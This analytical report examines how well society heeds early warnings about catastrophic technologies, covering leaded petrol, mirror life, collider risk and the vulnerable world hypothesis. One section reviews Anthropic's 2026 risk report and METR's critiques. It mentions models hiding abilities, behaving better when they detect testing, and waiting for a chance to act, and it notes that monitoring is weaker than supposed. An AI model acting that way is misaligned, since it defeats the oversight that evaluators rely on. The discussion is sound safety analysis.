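Physicians had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In 1922 a chemist at the US Public Health Service warned that exhaust from leaded petrol might leave lead dust along busy roads. Midgley himself was recovering from lead poisoning in early 1923, shortly before the first leaded petrol went on sale. In October 1924 workers at a New Jersey plant that made the additive began to hallucinate, and five of them died. New York and several other places banned the fuel, and in May 1925 the manufacturer suspended sales while the Surgeon General held a public conference.

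The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted with unusual accuracy that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. A government committee then examined about 250 drivers and garage workers in Ohio over a few months, found no good grounds for a ban, and recommended further research. Sales resumed in 1926. Industry paid for nearly all of the research over the next four decades, and its leading scientist held that restrictions should wait for proof of harm.

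In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried far more lead than their ancestors had. American regulators began to restrict lead in petrol in 1973, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet other pollution rules. In 1979 the paediatrician Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996 and the European Union did so in 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Needleman co-wrote the chapter on leaded petrol in the second volume (2013) of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*.

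Leaded petrol is strong evidence against the idea that nobody announces a danger. Henderson and others publicly warned of the danger and gave reasons when the product had been on sale for two years and was still easy to withdraw. The case mostly fits the third version of the argument, in which people recognise a danger and fail to act. Ambiguity also mattered. The concentrated additive had indisputably killed factory workers, but nobody in 1925 could measure the effect of small daily doses on a child in the street. A study lasting a few months was likely to miss a slow poison.

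CFCs and leaded petrol both did harm slowly. This gave people time to act on CFCs but hid the damage from lead, mostly because scientists could measure one earlier than the other. From 1971 they could track CFCs in the air and calculate what the gases would do decades later. They had no comparable method for lead until leaded petrol had been in use for forty years, and by then refineries and engines depended on it.

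### Mousepox

In early 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had unintentionally made a virus more lethal. They had modified mousepox, which infects mice but not people, while trying to make a contraceptive vaccine to control plagues of mice. The modified virus killed mice that should have survived it, including many that the researchers had vaccinated. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, they quickly saw that a similar change might make smallpox more dangerous.

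The team discussed the problem with colleagues and officials before publishing. People who favoured publication argued that governments and other researchers needed the warning, and that someone else would stumble on the same effect. Opponents thought that an openly published paper could give ideas to someone who wanted a weapon. Later that year, in the same journal, two other Australian virologists argued that anyone familiar with earlier work could have predicted the outcome that had surprised the team.

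The timing condition from the first section is hard to meet here, because the mousepox researchers recognised the danger only after they had produced the result. They could have withheld the paper, but review before publication cannot undo an experiment, and it works only if everyone who knows the result keeps quiet. Szilárd had trouble arranging that with a few dozen physicists. In 2003 the editors of leading journals agreed to sometimes alter or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit, and an American expert committee proposed that institutions review certain kinds of experiment before they start. Governments took up the committee's idea again in their gain-of-function policies after COVID-19. No known attack or outbreak has come from the mousepox work, which is reassuring but does not settle whether publishing it was wise.

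### Mirror life

Scientists have warned about mirror life before anyone can make it. Many biological molecules have a handedness, called chirality, which means they can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each molecule. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all of these molecules at once. A laboratory might eventually build one.

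In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, supported by a 299-page technical report, about mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that living things recognise each other largely by molecular shape. The immune systems of people, animals and plants rely on this, and experiments have found that mirror proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies. The viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect a very wide range of hosts and spread through the environment with few natural enemies. The scientists say they cannot rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

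They also doubt that safeguards and countermeasures would be enough. Engineers could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but evolution or human error could defeat this, and someone who had the contained version could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Drugs and resistant crops would protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. The benefits look small, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. They conclude that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence of safety emerges. They ask funders not to support attempts to create them and governments to consider controls on the final precursors, but would leave most research on mirror molecules unrestricted.

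Adamala and colleagues judged that the technology was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Two of them, writing for Think Global Health, gave a range of 10 to 30 years. For the timing condition, this means the lead time could be longer than for any other danger in this section. But if the scientists are right that no one could recall an escaped mirror bacterium or keep its recipe secure, the point of no return may come when somebody first builds one, well before anyone falls ill.

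Some disagreement remains, mostly about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. British government science advisers have noted that reversed molecules could help a bacterium evade the immune system but could also spoil some of the ways bacteria infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' Russian-language report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that a mirror bacterium could also use fewer of the available nutrients. Adamala and colleagues accept this handicap but think that freedom from predators might outweigh it. No one has observed such an organism, so both sides have to infer how it would behave from its parts.

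Official bodies have mostly taken the warning seriously. According to kz24.news, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned in 2026 that mirror cells could be catastrophic in some scenarios, and the World Health Organization also estimated that the technology was at least about ten years away. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy for preventing anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. Specialists met in Singapore on 28 September, after earlier meetings in Paris and Manchester. *The Economist* has called for a funding ban, checks on orders for unusual biochemical components and limits on AI systems that could help. None of these measures legally binds a laboratory. But Focus.ua's *Зеркальная жизнь — очень плохая идея* reports that the synthetic biologist John Glass said in 2025 that almost everyone agreed mirror life was a very bad idea, and that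 researchers know of no group actively trying to make it.

Recognition came so early here mainly because the mechanism was already familiar. Louis Pasteur discovered chirality in 1848, and immunologists already knew how much immune responses depend on molecular shape. A bacterium made of mirror molecules would be new, but its behaviour follows from known biology, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* considers such cases tractable. The target is also specific. Such a bacterium either exists or does not, and experts can list what is still needed to build one. It is much harder to say in advance what an open-ended technology will be able to do.

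Knowledge alone was not enough, though. The first warnings, which Focus.ua dates to 1992, had little effect for three decades. In the 2024 group, immunologists and ecologists had time for a long joint analysis with the people who wanted to build mirror cells. Most members were sceptical at first, and several gave up a long-term research goal of their own. That was probably easier because nobody was earning money from mirror bacteria. Midgley's employers, by contrast, had a product to sell, and the physicists of 1939 feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first.

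The danger could still turn out to be much smaller than the 2024 group fears. The group recommends against building a mirror bacterium, which would be the most direct test, but researchers can study how mirror molecules interact with immune systems without building one, and the group asks for that work. If the results were consistently reassuring, the case for a ban would weaken.

### Recombinant DNA and the false alarms

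Biologists had warned about their own field before. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. The usual host was a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut, and some researchers worried that a modified strain might escape and spread cancer or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. The following February about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most work could resume under containment matched to its estimated risk, and that some experiments should wait.

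The US National Institutes of Health turned this into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within three years, as experiments suggested that the laboratory strains survived poorly outside and that the feared hazards were unlikely. Strict containment might explain why no epidemic came in the first few years, but laboratories have since done far more of this work under lighter rules without causing one, so the original fear was probably much too large. The alarm delayed some experiments by months and made others more expensive for a few years.

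Asilomar is evidence against the claim that insiders will keep quiet. The inventors of the technique were the first to raise concerns, while it was still new. A temporary measure took effect at once because the field was small and most of it depended on a few public funders. Asilomar is also a reason not to treat agreement among eminent scientists as proof of danger, which matters for mirror life because warnings about it have similar support. Making the 1976 rules too strict risked little harm because the people who wrote them could loosen them as results came in.

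A second false alarm had worse consequences. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and in officials' experience a new strain had always led to a major epidemic. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* describes how the Ford administration decided to vaccinate all 200 million or so Americans. Officials were concerned about response time because most of the vaccine had arrived too late in the 1957 pandemic. They did not openly discuss a proposal to make the vaccine but store it until the danger was clearer, apparently because distribution would take too long.

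The epidemic did not come. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the government halted the programme in December, after 107 reported cases of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. Hansen and Tickner still do not think the decision was obviously wrong given what officials knew, and they may be right about producing the vaccine. But injecting it into people was a separate decision, and there was evidence available that this was not urgent. In a British trial that deliberately gave six volunteers the virus, only four developed symptoms, all minor.

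### How common are false alarms?

No one can judge from individual cases how far to trust the next warning. The most ambitious collection of cases is the first volume of *Late lessons* (2001), published by the European Environment Agency, an EU body that supplies information for environmental policy. It contains 14 case studies, including CFCs and asbestos. Each had to cover when the first credible warning came, what authorities did about it, the resulting costs and what others could learn. A British factory inspector described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and in 1998 the British government decided to ban the last common form of asbestos. The agency concluded that no one could have foreseen some costly consequences, but that in other cases authorities ignored even "loud and late" warnings.

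All 14 are false negatives, real dangers that authorities had treated as harmless. The editors admit that most of the authors took part in the events they describe and hold strong views. Farman, for example, wrote the chapter on CFCs. The editors also asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and say that no suitable ones emerged. Maynard, reviewing the book in *Late lessons from early warnings*, called this "a very odd statement". If a regulator rejects a drug after a worrying laboratory test, nobody learns whether the drug would have hurt anyone. The volume therefore cannot show how often regulators get things right.

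Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in the 2013 volume. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not there. They classified the cases as follows.

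| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner identify four false alarms: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. The sweetener saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but by a mechanism that seems irrelevant to people. Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, did less damage in 1971 than officials expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

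The common objection that people who favour precaution picked the cases is fair for the 14 case studies of 2001. But most of the 88 alleged false alarms came from a handful of books and articles by critics of precaution, who had a strong reason to choose examples that made it look bad. Of the risks they called false alarms, 28 were real, including acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer, which counts against those critics.

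The classification is easier to attack. Cox (2007) argued in *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to an earlier version of the study, that the study's criteria can label a nonexistent risk "real", for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measured values, or a disputed statistical association as a proven cause. The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of precaution, complained in Cambridge Network's *The perils of precaution* that the study's definition counts an alarm as false only if a regulator acted on it. That complaint is sound, although the Alliance wrongly says that the study treated the MMR vaccine as an undecided case. Hansen and Tickner list it as an unregulated alarm. Proving safety is also very hard. Hansen and Tickner themselves note that the international cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to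 humans".

These choices change the answer a great deal. Four out of 88 is under 5%, but in many of the 88 cases nobody yet knows the truth. Of the 32 cases with a clear verdict of real or false, 4 were false, or 12.5%. Whether a regulator acted on a warning is irrelevant to someone deciding whether to believe it, so the 11 unregulated alarms belong in the count too. Not all of them were baseless, but if they were, the share of false alarms would be 15 out of 43, or 35%. If every open case also turned out to be harmless, it would be 47 out of 75, or 63%.

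None of these figures is a base rate for warnings in general, because critics of regulation do not pick their examples at random. The list omits recombinant DNA, which looks like a strong candidate for a false positive, and almost none of the 88 cases concerns a catastrophe on the scale this report considers. The study does show that the claim "most scares are false" lacks support even in its proponents' favourite examples. It also shows that the claim "false alarms are rare" depends heavily on how Hansen and Tickner classified the doubtful cases.

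The table below compares the main cases. Response time here means the time people actually took.

| Case | Who recognised the danger, and when | Response time | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Two university chemists, 1974 | 4 years to the first American ban, 13 to a binding treaty | Too late to prevent the ozone hole, early enough for recovery |
| Leaded petrol | Public-health scientists, 1922–25 | About 50 years to the first lasting American limits | No |
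| Mousepox | The researchers, once they had the result | About 2 years to a joint policy on publication | Too late to prevent the result; no known harm |
| Mirror life | A few scientists in 1992, a large expert group in 2024 | Still running | Undecided, with perhaps 10 to 30 years from 2024 |
| Recombinant DNA | The inventors, 1973–74 | Immediate pause, about 2 years to federal guidelines | Yes, but the danger was far smaller than feared |
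| Swine flu | US health officials, early 1976 | About 8 months to the first vaccinations | Yes, but no epidemic came |

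## How far can a safety check made before the first test be trusted?

If building a single mirror bacterium could cause a disaster, nobody could safely find out by trying. Physicists have faced the same problem with bombs and particle colliders. They asked beforehand whether the first test could cause a catastrophe, and they had to answer mostly by argument because they feared the test itself. Experts in such cases raise the danger while they can still cancel the test, so the remaining question is whether their answer is right.

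### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to work out how to design an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released would heat the air nearby, and the reaction might then spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Oppenheimer still took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan and discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton.

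Teller and Emil Konopinski kept working on the question at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory. They and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a classified report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually called LA-602. IFPAN, the physics institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences, dates the report to April 1946, nine months after the first bomb test, so an earlier version of the work reassured people before the test.

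A nuclear fire in the air can spread only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and compared them:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

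Above 1, the fire dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other at such temperatures, so the three physicists adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch, and that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a high figure for the reactions they considered. They also checked hydrogen, which is scarce in ordinary air but might matter if a bomb raised clouds of steam over the ocean.

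Even on these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees and thousands of times hotter than the centre of the sun. A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air to that temperature, because energetic particles would escape from a small one before passing on their energy. For a sphere of air 57 metres in radius, the physicists estimated that more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material would have to burn completely and transfer all its energy to the air. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, most of which did not fission. In such a large fireball, escaping radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry away more energy, increasing the safety margin.

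Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they admitted that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, which made further work "highly desirable". They could not entirely exclude a more complicated way for the air to burn. They also pointed out that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe by shocking the ground and contaminating the atmosphere with radioactivity.

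The participants later remembered more certainty than this. In a 1991 interview, quoted in part by undefined314 on an internet physics forum, Bethe recalled that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". Compton, by contrast, told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the odds of disaster had been worse than about three in a million. Bethe objected in 1976 that ignition was not a matter of probabilities. He was right that nitrogen either can burn in this way or cannot, but anyone deciding whether to go ahead in 1945 still had to consider the probability that the physicists had made a mistake.

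As far as anyone can tell, the physicists who checked whether the first atomic bomb could ignite the air made no serious mistake. Several countries have since exploded bombs more than a hundred times as powerful, and the largest Soviet bomb was about two thousand times as powerful, but none ignited the air. The check was also good by most standards. The physicists worked out a specific mechanism, chose pessimistic values for what they did not know, and wrote down where their argument was weakest.

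### Castle Bravo

Nine years after the first test, many of the same experts at the same laboratory got a simpler question wrong. Castle Bravo, the bomb mentioned at the start, used a solid fuel of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7. The designers knew that a neutron splits lithium-6 and produces tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, which fuses readily with deuterium:

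lithium-6 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium

They expected lithium-7 to absorb a neutron and turn into lithium-8, which decays in about a second, far too late to affect an explosion that is over in a millionth of a second. This is how lithium-7 behaves when the neutron is slow. A fast neutron breaks it apart:

lithium-7 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium + neutron

Most of the lithium, which the designers had treated as almost inert, was therefore fuel. Its reaction also released a neutron to replace the one it absorbed, so it did not use up the neutrons that drove the rest of the explosion. The extra tritium caused more fusion, which released more fast neutrons, and these split more of the uranium around the fuel. On 1 March 1954 the bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll with a yield of 15 megatons, two and a half times the predicted 6. Fallout reached inhabited islands, which the Americans evacuated over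 the following days. It also reached the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

The designers needed no new physics to predict the yield correctly. They had all the relevant theory and could have measured the reaction in a laboratory. They were also thinking hard about lithium, since the test was meant to try it as a fuel. Their mistake was to carry over an assumption to conditions in which it no longer held, so a reviewer who repeated their arithmetic would also have got 6 megatons.

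Bravo's error, a factor of 2.5, was larger than the 1.6 safety factor in LA-602, but this doesn't show that the world had a narrow escape. The Bravo figure was a best estimate, which can easily be wrong in either direction, and another bomb in the same series produced only about a tenth of its expected yield. LA-602 used values that were meant to be too high. It assumed that nitrogen nuclei react every time they touch, so an overlooked reaction between them would have had to exceed even that rate. The 1.6 also applied only at a temperature that no planned bomb could produce in enough air. Still, pessimistic values protect only against errors in the quantities people have thought of. Toby Ord remarks in *The Precipice* (2020) that American physicists made two major thermonuclear calculations and got one right and one wrong. He doesn't infer a 50% error rate from two cases, but says this is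 not the reliability one would want when the future of humanity is at stake.

### Particle colliders and the argument from cosmic rays

Physicists had a better kind of evidence when people began to worry about particle colliders. In 1999 the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine in New York state that smashes gold nuclei together, was about to start. After newspapers reported fears that it might destroy the earth, the laboratory's director asked four physicists, led by Robert Jaffe, to review the possibilities. They considered whether a collision could create a black hole, or tip empty space into a more stable state that would destroy everything as it spread. The scenario that needed the most work involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

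Theory suggested that none of this would happen, and the reviewers also had an argument that did not depend on strangelet theory being right. Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. The moon has no atmosphere to shield it, so heavy nuclei hit its surface directly. If such collisions could turn a world into strange matter, the moon should have changed long ago.

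Physicists noticed a gap in this argument at the time. When a cosmic ray hits the moon, whatever it creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light, and a fragile strangelet might break up before it could do harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle can be almost at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, working at the European laboratory CERN, therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some strangelets from these collisions would be slow, drift into stars and make them explode. They used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to calculate that ten years of RHIC had at most about a 2 in 100 million chance of causing a disaster.

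The reviewers presented this upper limit on the risk as reassuring, but the physicist Adrian Kent multiplied it by the world's population of six billion and got an expected 120 deaths. He argued in 2004 that nobody would call an experiment safe if it were expected to kill 120 people, and that the reviewers had never explained how small a risk of ending the world would be acceptable. The limit was not an estimate, and the true risk may be zero, but Kent's complaint is still fair because the reviewers offered the limit as proof of safety.

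CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised the question again. A cosmic ray hitting a stationary proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision. In 2008 CERN's safety group estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least that energy have hit the earth since it formed, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. For black holes, the cosmic-ray argument had the same gap as before, since a fast, uncharged black hole made by a cosmic ray could pass straight through the earth, while a slow one from the LHC might stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed most of this gap with white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Astronomers can see many very old ones, which should be gone if collisions at these energies made black holes that could quickly consume a planet.

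The usual theoretical reassurance was that tiny black holes evaporate through a process Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s, which nobody had observed by 2008. The argument from dense stars works even if Hawking was wrong, but it still needs some theory, for instance about how fast a black hole grows inside a star.

Nobody could be alive to observe that the earth had been destroyed, so our survival is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made this point in 2005 and got around the problem by using the date the earth formed. If cosmic disasters regularly sterilised planets, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, and the earth formed rather late. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind happen to a planet less than once in a billion years. Evidence from the moon and the dense stars partly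 avoids the same problem, because people could have seen that some of them were missing.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg put the general problem into a formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the LHC as their main case. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, the figure holds only if their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

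P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the chance of X if A is true. Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The first term is 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

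If the experts refined their figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would still be one in a million. A second argument that fails independently of the first would lower the total much more. If it also had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both would be flawed one time in a million, and the total would drop to about two in a billion. That is why the cosmic-ray argument was so valuable to the collider reviewers, who already had good theoretical reasons for confidence.

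An obvious objection is that the last two numbers in the example are guesses. Ord and colleagues tried to support the first, the chance that the argument is flawed, by looking at how often scientific journals retract papers or ought to, which suggests that roughly one in a thousand is not too high. But a retracted biology paper is not much like a safety review that several teams have checked. The second number is even harder to estimate. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so P(X|not A) is whatever one would have believed about the danger without the argument, and experts can differ enormously about that. If the calculated risk stays at one in a billion and only the guesses change, the totals are very different.

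| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 900 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |

A critic could fairly say that a method whose answers vary this much measures the user's mood. It could also make any harmless activity look dangerous if the user insisted on a high enough P(X|not A). But leaving out the second term amounts to guessing that it is zero. The formula seems most useful for deciding whether to believe a very small risk estimate. Accepting "one in a billion" at face value means believing that the product of the two guesses is less than one in a billion, which takes a lot of confidence when the argument is complicated and concerns something nobody has done before.

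### A safety argument for AI

AI developers now write safety arguments too, but they have nothing as firm as nuclear physics to base them on. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a 186-page assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models as of July. The company judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, to be low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the assessment for security specialists on ai.rud.is.

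Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case into eight claims. The company thinks its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears across all kinds of situations. If a model is misaligned only in certain situations, Anthropic expects its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most of the possible harm. The seventh claim is that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that the company has thought of the important ways things could go wrong, as Castle Bravo's designers would also have claimed to have done.

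METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the conclusion as their best guess. They relied mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

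Jurkovic and colleagues thought that the chance of their argument being flawed, P(not A), was fairly large, but that the chance of catastrophe if it was flawed, P(X|not A), was small. That is a reasonable basis for calling the total risk low, but it will not last if the models keep improving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed and that a flaw would lead to catastrophe one time in 100,000. The flawed case then adds one in a million to the total risk. If a later model is capable enough to raise the chance of catastrophe given a flaw to one in 1,000, the flawed case adds one in 10,000, even though the argument is the same and nobody has found a new problem with it.

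Anthropic offers several lines of evidence against hidden misalignment, including its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, and direct tests of the current ones. These look independent, which would count in their favour under the formula, but a model that behaves better when it can tell it is being tested could undermine more than one of them at once. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models get larger. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes a post in which the company also acknowledged that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

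Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A short review under those conditions is better at finding weak steps than missing ones. Checking the arithmetic for the Bravo test, for example, would not have revealed the reaction it left out.

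In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also accepted that the risk from two earlier models was low, partly because of what the models could not do. Reviewing the report on Claude Opus 4.6 the following March, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low, but it found some of the supporting claims weak and relied on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident. This record of use is the closest AI equivalent to the argument from cosmic rays, because it doesn't depend on understanding the model. It is much weaker evidence, because it covers weeks rather than billions of years and a misaligned model might wait for a better opportunity. It also cannot help with a check made before first use, and it is little evidence about the safety of a more capable successor.

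Limited capabilities may already offer less reassurance than they did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research itself. METR published it in November, after getting much fuller access to Anthropic's data. The evaluator agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

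## Would a world-ending technology cause smaller accidents first?

If nobody can fully trust a safety argument made before the first test, people might still hope to learn from experience, as they do in aviation. Investigators find out why planes crash, and later planes are safer. With a catastrophic technology, this works only if a smaller accident happens first, while there is still time to act on it. Some dangerous technologies would probably cause one, but others would not.

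### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put it back. Bostrom argues that humanity hasn't drawn one so far because "we have just been lucky", not because its technology policy has been careful.

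Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment imagines that Szilárd had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He could hardly persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. A government might shut down physics departments, but some of the expelled students would guess why. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments would probably be willing to try almost anything, but glass, metal and batteries would still be widely available.

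In this story, smaller disasters do come first, and the first destroyed city is an unmistakable warning. It comes too late because the recipe has already spread, and that can't be undone.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world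 GDP for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. They are not sorted by whether smaller harms would come first, but the examples suggest some answers.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Would smaller harms come first? |
|---|---|---|
| 1: mass destruction becomes easy | Easy nukes | Usually, but not if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions |
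| 2a: powerful actors gain by attacking | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Perhaps, as crises and near misses |
| 2b: many slightly harmful acts add up | Much worse global warming | Usually, unless the damage stays hidden and then arrives abruptly |
| 0: the technology carries a hidden risk | A physics experiment that turns the earth into strange matter | Probably not |

Castle Bravo suggests how a Type 0 disaster might happen. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physicists had instead made their mistake in the earlier calculation about igniting the air. If a nuclear explosion could have ignited the air, and the reason had been as easy to miss as the behaviour of lithium-7, the first nuclear test would have ended life on earth.

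Nobody chose the physics that makes nuclear bombs difficult to build, so it seems fair to call that case "lucky". Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, agrees that there was no reason in advance why household ingredients could not have worked, and mentions that a chain reaction once started naturally in uranium ore in Gabon. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical that small groups are generally becoming able to do more damage. In a reply to Bostrom, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says that nobody has produced a data series showing this for guns, germs or hacking. It is reasonable to ask for such data on Type 1 dangers, which should show up in it before the worst happens, but it would not help with Type 0 dangers, where there might be no trend to measure.

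### A planet where fire is unknown

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes a planet whose inhabitants live with a Type 0 danger and have no idea of it. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coat of magnesium oxide. Nobody there has ever seen a fire. But with a little oxygen and an intense spark, someone could ignite the sand. Magnesium burns so hot that it can take the oxygen it needs out of carbon dioxide:

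2Mg + CO₂ → 2MgO + C

The fire could therefore spread across the planet on its own. The idea would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, after which it would be trivial to carry out.

Nielsen uses the planet to argue that such a danger is possible under familiar laws of nature. The example doesn't show how likely one is on earth, and Nielsen admits making only basic checks of the chemistry. The inhabitants might also get a warning, because a chemist who tried the reaction with a gram of sand in a sealed flask would see a flash and could work out the danger. A small, contained test like this is possible when the danger depends on scale, but only if someone thinks to contain the reaction before trying it.

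Nielsen rejects a common reply to such stories, which is that a disaster that was easy to cause would already have happened by chance. People have said this about ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. Nielsen answers that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random motion have tried only a tiny fraction of them. A person who understands water can search for the dangerous arrangement directly. The cosmic-ray argument for the safety of particle colliders avoids this objection fairly well because very similar collisions have occurred in nature an enormous number of times, but nobody can say that of an engineered organism or a new kind of software.

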